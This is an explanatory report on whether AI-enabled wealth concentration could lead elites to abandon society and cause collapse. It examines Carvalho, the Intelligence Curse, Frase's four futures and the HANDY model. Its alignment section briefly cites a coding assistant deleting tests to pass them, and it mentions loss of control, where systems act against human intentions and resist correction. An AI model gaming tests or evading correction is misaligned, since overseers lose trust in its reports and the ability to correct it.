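# Elite withdrawal and social collapse: the catastrophic risk of AI-enabled inequality

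## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

Elite withdrawal is one proposed way that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a social catastrophe. In this scenario, a small group that owns the AI systems grows very rich and stops needing other people's work. Its members then cut ties with everyone else, and the rest of society declines or collapses.

In one possible version of the scenario, a few thousand families own the companies that run the most capable AI, along with the data centres, power plants, mines and robot factories they depend on. Software does the engineering, accounting and legal work, and robots build, farm, nurse and stand guard. These families used to pay wages to millions of people, and taxes to the governments that schooled and policed them. Machines now do the same work for less, so the families stop paying wages, and they use their political influence to end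 most of the taxes too. They move to estates with their own power, food and security. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes similar "isolated palace households" as part of a catastrophic tail risk. Life continues on the estates while shops elsewhere lose their customers, and then hospitals and police forces lose their funding.

That story contains four claims:

1. AI ends the owners' need for other people.
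2. The owners withdraw.
3. The rest of society declines or collapses.
4. The owners survive this.

The whole scenario is less likely than any one of its four claims. Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole scenario a chance of one in sixteen, or about 6%. But a catastrophe doesn't require all four claims to be true. If the owners withdraw, society collapses, and the owners then find they can't live without it, the result is worse than in the full scenario.

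### What each claim involves

In this report, "elite" means the small group of people who own most productive capital or control the state. Examples include an AI company founder who holds a large block of its shares and the leaders of a ruling party. Sometimes the same people own the capital and control the state. When they don't, owners rely on courts and soldiers controlled by others to protect their property, so it matters which group a prediction is about.

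For the first claim to hold, AI would have to end mutual dependence, the condition in which owners need workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and these people need owners. When workers at a car plant strike, the owner loses output and the workers lose pay, so both have a reason to settle. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks democracy rests on something similar. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026) quotes his view that the balance of power depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value".

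Economists often track the position of workers through the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. If a country's income is $100 billion and $60 billion of it goes to people for their work, the labour share is 60%. The labour share is an imperfect measure of how much owners depend on workers. An oil state might pay its few thousand engineers a tiny fraction of national income and still be unable to function without them. So a falling labour share would show that workers were getting a smaller share of income, but not that owners could do without them.

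Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology that might let owners do without workers entirely, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. A single system could keep a company's books, draft its contracts, write its software and pick up an office job it wasn't designed for. Today's systems do parts of this. An OpenAI researcher told Sun that the company's models win over 80% of comparisons with human professionals on a test covering 44 occupations. But the definition covers only mental work. AGI could plan a harvest without being able to bring it in, so Carvalho pairs it with humanoid robots.

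The scenario also requires the machines to do what their owners want. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. For example, if a user asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, an aligned assistant fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. Owners who replaced their guards and engineers with misaligned machines would still be dependent, now on systems that higher pay could not make reliable. The scenario therefore assumes that alignment works at least for the owners, and leaves open whether the AI serves anyone else.

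Withdrawal, the second claim, means that elites end their economic, social or political ties with the rest of society. They can end economic ties by replacing their last human employees, social ties by moving to a private settlement with its own school and clinic, and political ties by giving up citizenship to escape taxes. They can also end one kind of tie and keep another. For example, a billionaire who lives on a private island may still employ 100,000 people on the mainland. Withdrawal does not follow automatically from the first claim, because elites who don't need other people may still deal with them out of affection, conscience, habit or fear, or because the law requires it.

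The third claim covers a wide range of outcomes, and "collapse" is often used loosely for all of them. Here social collapse means a large and lasting loss of population, production or public order across a society. Britain after the end of Roman rule is a standard example: towns emptied, and coinage and mass-produced pottery largely went out of use for generations. A three-year recession doesn't meet this definition, and neither does the "permanent underclass", an idea that Sun found circulating among AI workers in San Francisco. Those who believe in it think people have limited time to build wealth before machines replace human labour, after which everyone will stay in their current class and most will live on meagre welfare. Sun adds that most economists and AI experts don't expect this. The first claim would be true in that future, but somebody would still be paying for welfare and society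 would not have collapsed.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, distinguish a global catastrophe, which does serious damage to human well-being worldwide, from "lock-in", where important features of the world stay fixed for an extremely long time. A permanent underclass would be an example of lock-in, and it could be very bad. They also think it is unclear whether AI will make wealth and political power more or less equal.

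The fourth claim, about surviving the collapse, depends on insulation, which means being protected from harms that fall on everyone else. Insulation doesn't require withdrawal. A household with its own well and generator can get through a long blackout while still employing half the village. A family alone on an island has largely withdrawn but may not be insulated, since a new virus could still arrive with the supply boat, and a broken water pump could be fatal if nobody makes the parts any more.

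### Two versions of the story

People often use the same words for two different stories. In the escape version, something else causes the collapse, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a run of failed harvests, and elites get away from it. AI may matter only because it made them rich enough to prepare, or because robots could keep a refuge running. In the abandonment version, the withdrawal itself causes the collapse, because wages, spending and tax revenue disappear when the owners leave.

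The escape and abandonment versions differ in their order of events, the evidence that bears on them, and their remedies. A billionaire's bunker suggests that its owner fears a disaster and hopes to outlast it, but it is weak evidence that the owner intends to stop employing people. Preventing a pandemic would address one instance of the escape version but would not address abandonment. The two can still overlap, because people who trust their refuge have less reason to spend money on preventing the disaster.

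The abandonment version also leaves unexplained why the owners' departure would cause a collapse. If they left, everyone else would still have their labor, their skills and one another as customers, and could go on growing food and cutting hair for each other, as people did before the owners' companies existed. Withdrawal would cause a collapse only if the owners took with them, or controlled from a distance, resources such as farmland, energy, machinery or the tax revenue that pays for public order. How much the rest of society would have left therefore depends on how much of these the owners hold.

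### How concentrated ownership is now

In the United States, the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, and the bottom half held 2.3%. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) takes both figures from the Federal Reserve, whose series begins in 1989 and has never shown a higher share for the top 1%. That share has risen quickly of late, from 30.8% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.7% a year later, according to FRED's official data series *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. The bottom half's share was 3.5% in 1989 and peaked at 4.1% in 1992.

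These figures are estimates of net worth, which is everything a household owns minus everything it owes. According to the *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, Federal Reserve statisticians divide up national totals for each kind of asset and debt using a household survey that runs every three years. They interpolate between surveys and forecast beyond the latest one, so the newest figures are the least reliable.

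Wealth is also divided unequally within the top 1%. The top 0.1%, about 137,000 households with an average wealth of about $204 million, hold 15% of the country's wealth, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*. More than half of their assets are in stocks and mutual funds, so they have gained from a market driven up by AI and technology companies. It is unknown whether they own a larger share of the AI companies than of other companies, because the Fed's method assumes that every group holds the same mix of stocks. The economist Eric Zwick, who pointed this out to Osmonbekov, suspects that the gap has widened recently more because of the particular shocks of these years than because of deep change in the economy.

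A common way to squeeze a whole distribution into one number is the Gini coefficient. Take every pair of people, average the gap between them, and divide by twice the mean:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is what person $i$ has, $n$ is the number of people and $\bar{x}$ is the mean. Perfect equality gives 0. If one person has everything, the result is 0.8 in a population of five and approaches 1 as the population grows. The American wealth shares for mid-2026 give about 0.75, assuming that households within each of the Fed's four main wealth groups are equally rich. The true figure must be higher because this assumption ignores the gaps inside each group.

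The Gini coefficient is a rather poor measure for this scenario, and the share of wealth held by the richest people is a better one. If the top 1% held 32.5% of all wealth and everyone else split the rest equally, the Gini coefficient would be only 0.315.

Worldwide, the top 10% of adults own three-quarters of all wealth, the top 1% own 37% and the bottom half own 2%, according to 2025 estimates in *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026. If the wealthy left and kept what they own, the bottom half would have only that 2% to start again with. Income is less concentrated, with 53% going to the top 10% of earners and 8% to the bottom half. The wealth of the poorest half has grown by about 3.4% a year over the past three decades, slightly faster than that of the top 1%, but billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8% a year.

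The same report helps define "the small group". The global top 1% contains 56 million adults, about the adult population of the United Kingdom. A group that size is a society in itself, and many of its members presumably live on salaries that automation could end. The families in the story above are closer to the billionaires, of whom UBS (2026), a bank that serves many of them, counts 3,302. Their combined wealth rose by nearly 25% in 2026 to $19.7 trillion. UBS also identifies 440 "moonshot" billionaires, who put large sums into risky new technologies and together hold $5.6 trillion. *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world* (Hong, 2026) reports that AI makes up nearly 40% of that. This comes to roughly $2.2 trillion, which is already a large sum but only 11% of all billionaire wealth.

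None of these figures measures control of AI itself. One way to estimate that is to count AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures capacity in multiples of the processing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and its count misses some owners. Ownership also doesn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, but by its median estimates OpenAI was using more computing capacity than any other AI developer in December 2025.

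Shares can also come without votes, so the people who profit most from an AI system may not be the ones who decide what it does. Anthropic's plan for going public creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports projections that Amazon and Google would own those shares of the company, generally without votes, while a company belonging to the founders would hold 50.1% of the voting power.

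The size of a fortune today is a poor measure of its owner's independence for another reason. A share is a claim on future profits, and those profits currently come from customers, most of whom live on wages or pensions. An owner whose wealth is mainly in shares therefore still depends on the rest of society.

### Where the disagreements lie

There are roughly four views of the scenario. Some writers expect elites to abandon people they no longer need. Others argue that very unequal societies collapse and bring their elites down with them. Optimists expect the gains from AI to spread widely, through cheaper goods, new kinds of work or redistribution. Many people who work on AI safety think the greater danger is loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. These views differ partly over values, but much of the dispute is over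 facts. People disagree about whether owners will stop needing human workers. They also disagree about whether inequality and automation cause unrest and, if so, whether the threat of revolt can still win concessions from a government with automated police. Another question is how far the rich can live apart from everyone else, in ordinary times or in a private refuge after a disaster. The first view holds only if owners can do without workers and revolt is no longer an effective threat, and the second only if the rich cannot live apart indefinitely.

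## The case that elites will abandon people they no longer need

Farm horses are the usual precedent for the view that elites will abandon people they no longer need. The economist Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had on farms. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, report that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, but that only three million horses were left by 1960. Leontief remarked that, from a human point of view, "keeping all these idle horses would make little sense". Peter Frase applies that remark to workers in his book *Four Futures* (2016), according to Green (2018) in *Book Review*.

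The horses' decline came late but was quick. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no animals, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. By 1950 the horse population was 70% below its peak. Productivity figures would have given little warning. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (Leontief, 1979) notes that the measured productivity of horses rose steadily while tractors were replacing them, presumably because output was being divided by fewer horses.

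A technology can remove nearly all demand for one kind of labour, as it did with horses, but none has yet done so with people. *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2016) points out that US unemployment was above 10% when Leontief published an essay on the subject in September 1982, but has been at or below 5.5% in several periods since. More importantly for this view, a farmer could get rid of an idle horse without anyone's consent, whereas idle people may own land, vote, have rich relatives, or revolt. Anyone who expects elites to abandon them has to explain why none of this would protect them.

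### Carvalho's path to abandonment

In Carvalho's explanation, which is the most detailed, companies, governments and families each adapt to AI in ways that make sense at the time. Without conspiring, they create a society that few of them would have chosen.

The process begins with economic concentration. Governments that fear China and badly want growth exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them, and guard their secrets. With cheap capital and light regulation, these companies buy up power plants, chip makers and logistics firms. Once a business has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its operations around an AI system, it can't easily go back, so the supplier can raise its price enough to take most of the business's profit. (Economists call this the hold-up problem.) Political power follows, because the same supplier could cut off a company it dislikes,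 or a whole country. As wages disappear, so does income tax, and governments that need AI companies for revenue have to let those companies influence public spending.

This part of the argument holds only if a few firms dominate AI and don't undercut one another. If anyone could build equally good AI cheaply, customers facing a price rise would switch. Carvalho dated his first version 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap, open R1 model, and he accepts that R1 made such competition more likely. He thinks concentration would then be milder, though companies selling AI applications might still become very powerful.

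The rest of Carvalho's path does not depend on a few firms dominating AI. If AGI were cheap, the new elite would be people who already had capital and connections, rather than the founders of AI companies, and they would need workers just as little. His main remedy is for competition authorities to stop anyone from controlling too much of the economy, but a thousand competing owners who needed no workers could still lose interest in everyone else. He separately proposes choosing some legislators by lot to address that problem.

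Carvalho expects democratic institutions to fail next. He thinks European elites accepted democracy and welfare states largely because unrest threatened their safety and their factories. Owners who need neither skilled nor manual workers have no material interest in public schools or hospitals, and he expects them to oppose a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work). He also expects surveillance and immersive virtual worlds to make protest rarer. Local governments in China already use surveillance against unrest.

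In the last part of the path, people become less skilled. Carvalho's example is a school pupil deciding whether to learn to code. DeepMind's first AlphaCode system performed about as well as the median entrant in coding competitions, and its successor beat 85% of entrants, so the pupil now has less reason to learn. If enough pupils give up, the same system might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. Firms would then have more reason to use it, and later pupils would have even less reason to learn. Skills could decline further because practice at one task helps with others, people learn from classmates and colleagues, and children in a neighbourhood where nobody works have fewer examples to copy.

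His evidence for a loss of skills is thin. He points to the decline of literacy in Europe after the fall of the western Roman Empire, and to Indigenous societies that lost long-practised ways of living under colonial rule. But colonial governments also took people's land and children, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens when people merely stop being hired. He also cites studies in which AI currently makes customer-support staff, doctors and programmers more productive. Still, a loss of skills would matter a great deal to the scenario, because people the owners left behind would find it much harder to support each other if they had never learned how.

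### The household that leaves the market

Carvalho imagines a rich family that stops trading with the outside world. The family owns a car factory. Today it sells the cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks, cleaners and gardeners. With good enough AI, it could convert the factory to make robots. The robots would do the housework and grow food and cotton on the family's land, leaving the family with little to buy.

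To illustrate the effect on the tax base, suppose the factory sells $500 million worth of cars a year, pays $300 million to suppliers and $100 million in wages, and leaves the family with $100 million in profit, of which it spends $40 million. If the state takes 20% of profits, 25% of wages and 10% of the family's spending, it collects $20 million, $25 million and $4 million, or $49 million in all. After the conversion it collects none of this, even though the family lives as well as before. Workers also lose $100 million in wages and suppliers lose $300 million in orders, so the state loses whatever tax it collected on the workers' spending and on the suppliers' wages and profits. Carvalho adds that GDP would stop meaning much, since nobody sells what the robots produce.

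It's less clear why the family would want to do this. The factory makes 20,000 cars a year at $25,000 each, and could presumably make all the robots one household needs in a few weeks. Selling the rest would let the family buy things it can't make, such as advanced chips or new medicines. Trade usually beats self-sufficiency, even for someone who is better at making everything, as long as other people have something worth buying. Leaving the market therefore makes most sense if the customers have already lost their wages and have little to offer, or if the owners see trade as too heavily taxed or too dangerous. The household's exit would then deepen a collapse in incomes that had started elsewhere.

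Carvalho seems aware of the problem. He writes that wealthy families could "at least partially" supply themselves, and he suggests in a footnote that they might form a club and trade critical resources only with each other. A club is more believable than a family supplying itself alone, because no single family is likely to own a copper mine, a chip plant and a pharmaceutical laboratory. Trade within the club would also leave the state some transactions to tax.

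Even a fully self-sufficient household would own property, such as land, robots and a factory, that is easy enough to find. A government could tax the value of that property each year, which would force the household to sell something to raise the money. Carvalho is right that taxes on profits, wages and sales would fail, but a state willing and able to tax property could survive. That would depend on who controlled the state and whose orders its police followed.

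Carvalho thinks even feudal lords had ties to the people below them that a family with robots would not have. A lord specialised in violence and couldn't grow his own food or run his own estate, so he depended on a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith, a butcher and many others. He also owed his peasants protection in return for their labour.

Peasants were indispensable to their lords, who forced them to work. Carvalho also notes that Athenian citizens had time for philosophy because slaves did the work. This dependence gave masters a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to give them schools, votes or pensions. Those came later, and only in some of the societies that depended on labour. Ending dependence would therefore remove one protection against the worst treatment, but it wouldn't automatically undo everything people have won since.

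### The intelligence curse

Carvalho's household stops paying taxes, whereas Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, worry about a state that still collects plenty of tax, but no longer from ordinary people. Their model is the resource curse, the harm that a booming commodity sector can do to a country's overall growth (Frankel, *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy*). Many oil-rich countries, for example, have remained poorer than East Asian islands and peninsulas with few resources.

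Drago and Laine rely on a political explanation of the curse. A government funded by income tax earns more when its citizens are healthy, educated and free to start businesses, while one funded by oil, which political scientists call a rentier state, needs wells, pipelines and a port. In nineteenth-century Peru, for example, exports of guano, a fertiliser, brought in so much money that the government abolished a regressive domestic tax in 1855. According to a history that Drago and Laine quote in a forum discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, the guano money let the state exist with almost no contact with its own society, and so delayed its development.

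In the series, powerful actors (mainly states and companies) have two reasons to care about ordinary people:

1. People bring them money, through taxes or profits.
2. People can affect whether they stay in power, by voting or by threatening revolt.

AGI would remove the first reason, because states could tax AI companies and companies could run on AI instead of employees. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always prefer a human teacher, a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them either. *The Intelligence Curse* also gives reasons to expect a stronger effect than oil has had. Oil states still need people to run the government and the army, but AI could do those jobs. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out, whereas AI wouldn't run out.

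In the series, Drago and Laine also say that where states get their money can show whether the curse has begun. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenue looks more like that of these three countries.

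This is useful to track because governments publish the figures and AI could change them well before anyone lost a pension. But it measures how tempted a government is to neglect people, not whether it does. Norway is on the list of warning cases, yet it saved its oil money in a public fund and has some of the highest living standards in the world. The measure would also miss Carvalho's scenario. A family that makes everything at home pays no corporate tax, so the corporate share of tax revenue wouldn't grow as such families left the market.

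The two accounts disagree about what happens to the state. In Drago and Laine's account, the people who control the state grow rich on taxes from AI companies and stop needing anyone else. In Carvalho's, the owners escape the state and it runs out of money. A state living on AI taxes could afford to support everyone, and a working democracy might be enough to make it do so, but a bankrupt state couldn't support ordinary people even if every voter demanded it.

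The resource curse itself is disputed. Di John, in *Is There Really a Resource Curse*, surveys the research and finds significant shortcomings in several versions of the theory, including the rentier-state version. A 2009 paper by the economists Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad suggested that resource wealth may go with faster growth on average and have no consistent effect on the quality of institutions. In Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth*, a writer who had been convinced of the curse describes doubting it because of that paper. Orihuela (2017), in *Institutions and place*, describes a growing consensus that outcomes are mixed and that institutions are central to them. Economists still haven't settled the statistical question, and Daw (2025), in *Natural resources and development*, calls this body of work "nonconsensual".

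Drago and Laine accept part of this. They cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. On that evidence, established democracies have a decent chance of resisting an intelligence curse, while autocracies have a poor one. Drago and Laine are gloomier, because few countries are as well governed as Norway was when it found oil, and because they think AI would also weaken the second reason to care about people, the threat of revolt. Surveillance could spot nearly every plot, and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising. They conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI would succumb to the curse, even though that threat has pushed some oil-rich rulers, such as Oman's, to build welfare states.

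### Frase's four futures and the role of scarcity

Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine Jacobin, goes furthest, because one of his scenarios ends in mass killing. He set out his scenarios in the essay *Four Futures* (2011) and expanded on them in the 2016 book. He assumes that machines can do all the necessary work, and describes four possible worlds that differ in whether resources are plentiful and whether society is equal.

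| | Plentiful resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | Communism: people have what they need and work only if they want to | Socialism: nobody has to work, but planners limit how much each person can consume |
| **Hierarchy** | Rentism: owners charge everyone else for access to goods and designs | Exterminism: the rich wall themselves off and let the rest die, or kill them |

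Automation ends the owners' need for workers in all four of Frase's worlds, but the elite turns on everyone else in only one of them. In rentism, a machine can make any object for almost nothing, but a company owns the design and charges a fee each time someone uses it. The company needs customers who can pay, so owners as a group have a reason to keep money in people's hands, perhaps through a guaranteed income, although each owner would rather the others paid for it. Frase also thinks the rich value status and power over others and might show it by hiring servants they didn't need, which would give them another reason to want other people around.

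In exterminism, the elite fears that a large, poor and idle population will seize its property. Frase considers three responses. The rich could buy people off with welfare, but he thinks this would encourage people to demand more. They could hide on islands and in gated communities, but the danger outside would remain. Or they could remove the danger by killing the poor. If resources were plentiful, welfare would cost the rich little, but scarcity rules it out. In Karlin's interview with him, *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, Frase asks what would happen if giving everyone a decent life meant a lower standard of living for the elite.

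Carvalho's argument doesn't require this condition. His elite could live in complete abundance and still have no incentive to support anyone else, so people could starve even when there was plenty of food. His account of abandonment therefore requires less than Frase's, but it explains killing less well. Carvalho writes that elites might see no reason for the masses to exist once machines could serve them more efficiently, and his scenario ends with the rest of humanity eliminated. But seeing no reason for people to exist doesn't give elites a reason to kill them, just as most people have no use for the inhabitants of a distant village but don't want them dead.

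Frase does supply a reason, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of this case. In exterminism, the rich must be able to kill the poor yet still fear them enough to do it. If drones and surveillance made revolt hopeless, as Drago and Laine expect, most of that fear would disappear. The remaining motives would be the worry that the defences might one day fail and competition over resources, which could be serious. boundary 2's *a review of Peter Frase, Four Futures* objects that Frase assumes full automation instead of arguing for it, and that so many machines would need far more energy and materials. If so, robots and people might compete for the same land and electricity, and automation would probably cause scarcity.

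Most people might die without anyone setting out to kill them. Frase told Karlin that people in slums and refugee camps could die by "malign neglect" as wars, disasters and disease spread. This is more plausible than a planned genocide because no one has to order the killing or carry it out. Frase doesn't say how likely any of this is. Szetela (2020) notes that Frase expects the real future to combine all four worlds and to depend on political struggle, although the book contains little about how such struggles are won.

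### From having no incentive to doing nothing

All three accounts move from "elites will have no incentive to help" to "elites will not help". That step needs another premise, which a simple inequality makes visible. An elite will go on supporting people as long as

$$R + T + M > C$$

where $R$ is what it earns from them, $T$ is the trouble they could cause if it stopped, $M$ is the weight it gives to their welfare for any other reason, such as conscience, custom or law, and $C$ is the cost of supporting them. Full automation might reduce $R$ to zero, and automated policing might do the same to $T$. Even then, the elite abandons people only if $M$ is smaller than $C$.

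Retirees are a real case in which $R$ is small. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% in 1967 to 13% in 2000, and Carvalho cites research that attributes the entire drop to public pensions. He doubts that any government could end them. But their case doesn't show that elites would support a population that never worked. Retirees vote in large numbers, and today's workers expect to claim pensions themselves, so cutting retirees off would cause a lot of trouble.

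The cost of support might also fall. Giving eight billion people $2.15 a day, a poverty line that Drago and Laine cite, would cost about $6.3 trillion a year. The billionaires' combined $19.7 trillion would cover that for about three years. If AI made the same goods a hundred times cheaper, the cost would be $63 billion a year. A few dozen of the richest people could easily pay that, so people would be abandoned only if nearly every owner refused to help.

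This makes concentration matter in a way Carvalho doesn't discuss. Suppose each owner independently has a 1% chance of being willing to pay. Among today's 3,302 billionaires, about 33 would be willing. If only five people owned everything, there would be a 95% chance that none of them was willing. Real owners influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative, but having more owners does make it more likely that at least one is generous.

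Carvalho thinks $M$ will shrink because people care about those they deal with. Families who no longer employed, met or lived near ordinary people would, in his view, gradually stop seeing them as part of the same nation. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence about how fast or how far it would go, and some people give money to strangers in countries they have never visited.

Drago and Laine write that an incentive "does not mean that it will certainly happen", and that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia. Their main reply is that a generous state or company may lose to a ruthless one, so over time the ruthless ones remain, whatever most leaders would have preferred. On this view, a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. *The Intelligence Curse* takes a historical example from a 2024 paper by MacInnes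 and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield and society. Iron could arm much larger armies, and after it came into use, power spread out and inequality fell.

Competition is a good reason to worry about states close to war and companies fighting for customers, but a poor reason to worry about Carvalho's household. A family that makes everything itself has no market competitors who could undercut it if it fed the next town. It would still have to defend its land, but with real security and huge resources it could be kind without endangering itself. The abandonment view is therefore strongest for elites that remain rivals and need every resource for the contest.

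Some critics in the forum discussion thought that such economic pressures act too slowly to matter and that AI-enabled coups or propaganda were more urgent. The series' authors agreed that selection is often slow but replied that calendar time may be the wrong measure, presumably because fast AI could fit many rounds of competition into a few years. They added that coups become easier once people have lost their economic role.

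Their reply about abundance is harder to dismiss. They accept that great wealth would soften competition and might keep powerless people comfortable, but they argue that neither rivalry nor greed has a natural stopping point, and that people should doubt that any arrangement in which they have no power will last. Even a small risk adds up when people can't do anything about it. If each generation of owners had a 95% chance of continuing to support everyone else, the support would have slightly less than a 50% chance of lasting fourteen generations.

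## The case that unequal societies collapse and take their elites with them

Some writers think that elites who abandoned everyone else would eventually be ruined too. Wealth would protect them for years or even decades, but they would still depend on a society that grows food, keeps order and buys what they sell. Most of the arguments for this view predate modern AI, so it matters exactly what the elite depends on in each one.

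### The HANDY model

The best-known mathematical version of this view is the HANDY model. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted it from a standard model of wolves and rabbits, in which the wolves multiply, eat too many rabbits and then starve. In HANDY, people replace the wolves and nature replaces the rabbits. The model also adds a store of wealth and an elite that controls it. The store lets people keep eating for a while after they have overused the land.

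The model has four equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x}_C &= \beta_C x_C - \alpha_C x_C \\
\dot{x}_E &= \beta_E x_E - \alpha_E x_E \\
\dot{y} &= \gamma y(\lambda - y) - \delta x_C y \\
\dot{w} &= \delta x_C y - C_C - C_E
\end{aligned}$$

A dot means the change per year. The first two equations track the number of commoners, $x_C$, and elites, $x_E$, with birth rates $\beta$ and death rates $\alpha$. The third tracks natural resources, $y$, which regrow at a speed set by $\gamma$ up to a maximum of $\lambda$. Only commoners produce anything, and $\delta$ measures how much each of them extracts, so total production is $\delta x_C y$. That amount leaves nature and enters the store of wealth, $w$, from which commoners consume $C_C$ and elites consume $C_E$:

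$$C_C = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{w_{th}}\right) s x_C, \qquad C_E = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{w_{th}}\right) \kappa s x_E, \qquad w_{th} = \rho x_C + \kappa \rho x_E$$

Here $s$ is a subsistence wage, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of an elite's wage to a commoner's. The threshold $w_{th}$ is the smallest store that can cover everyone's full wage, and $\rho$ is the part of that threshold needed for each commoner. If the store falls to half the threshold, everyone's wage halves.

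Death rates depend on how much people get compared with subsistence:

$$\alpha_C = \alpha_m + \max\left(0, 1 - \frac{C_C}{s x_C}\right)(\alpha_M - \alpha_m)$$

The formula for elites is the same, with $C_E$ and $x_E$ in place of $C_C$ and $x_C$. Well-fed people die at the normal rate $\alpha_m$, and people with nothing to eat die at the famine rate $\alpha_M$.

This is why elites starve later. If $\kappa$ is 100 and everyone's pay halves, a commoner gets half of what is needed to live, while an elite still gets 50 times what is needed. Elites go hungry only once the store falls below a hundredth of the threshold. With the paper's usual birth rate of 3% a year and death rates between 1% and 7%, the number of commoners starts to fall when the store drops below two-thirds of the threshold, but the number of elites keeps growing until the store drops below 0.7% of the threshold.

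### A society that looks stable for 500 years

One simulation starts with 100 commoners, an elite of 0.001 people (meaningful only as a mathematical seed), untouched nature ($y = \lambda = 100$) and an empty store. The other values are $\kappa = 100$, $\gamma = 0.01$, $s = 0.0005$, $\rho = 0.005$ and $\delta = 6.67 \times 10^{-6}$. With no elite, this $\delta$ would support the largest possible population, 75,000 people, indefinitely.

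With the elite, the society looks almost the same for about 500 years. Then the elites' consumption drains the store, the commoners die out, and then the elites do too. Nature recovers completely, but nobody is left to use it. Motesharrei and colleagues call this a Type-L collapse because the society runs out of labour.

The timing follows from the birth and death rates. Once the commoners' population has settled, they are always slightly hungry, so their births and deaths are both 3% a year. Elites are never hungry, so their population grows by 2% a year. After 500 years there are still only about 20 of them. At that rate there would be 750 after roughly 680 years, and they would consume as much as 75,000 commoners, even though each elite would consume no more than before.

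In a Type-N collapse, nature runs out first. If each commoner extracts 15 times as much as in the first simulation, everyone dies within about 250 years of the store starting to shrink. This can happen without inequality, since a society with no elite also collapses if its workers extract 5.5 times the best rate.

Motesharrei and colleagues think the delay helps explain why past elites let their societies collapse. A "buffer of wealth" allowed them to carry on as usual while commoners were already suffering, and opponents of reform could point to centuries of apparent stability. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation added to the model, in which elites make no decisions and $\kappa$ stays the same however bad things get.

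Some unequal societies in the paper's model do survive, but they can still be terrible places to live. In one, elites consume ten times as much as commoners, and the birth rate is 6.5% a year for commoners and 2% for elites. Because the population is stable, 6.5% of commoners must also die each year, which implies a life expectancy of about 15 years.

### Objections and later versions

HANDY became famous before it was published, when the Guardian described it as a NASA-funded study of whether industrial civilisation was headed for collapse. NASA replied that the work was "not solicited, directed or reviewed by NASA" and that it did not endorse the conclusions, according to Wall in *NASA Clarifies Its Role in Civilization-Collapse Study*. The researchers had used tools developed for a separate NASA project. NASA did pay for some of the wider research, though its involvement doesn't affect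 whether the model is right. Motesharrei (2014) thanks the agency for partial funding in *Minimal Models of Human-Nature Interaction*, a dissertation that includes HANDY.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose work on collapse the paper cites repeatedly, called it "trivial and deeply flawed". He told Discover (*Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*) that "there is no evidence that elite consumption caused ancient societies to collapse". He also said the paper never defines collapse and mixes different processes. The anthropologist Steve Rayner noted that Chinese civilisation is about 4,000 years old, so whether old societies look fragile depends on where one society is said to end and the next to begin. WSWS (2014), a socialist site that might have welcomed the conclusion, called the method ahistorical and the results obvious.

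Tainter's objection is the most serious, because Motesharrei and colleagues chose their parameters to illustrate kinds of behaviour and did not fit them to any society. They give the Maya as an example of Type-L collapse and Easter Island as an example of Type-N. But *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent research has refuted the story of Easter Island's population collapse. Nine years after HANDY appeared, *Analysis and Simulations of the HANDY Model with Social Mobility* (Shillor and Ali Kadhim, 2023) still listed fitting the model to historical collapses as something worth trying.

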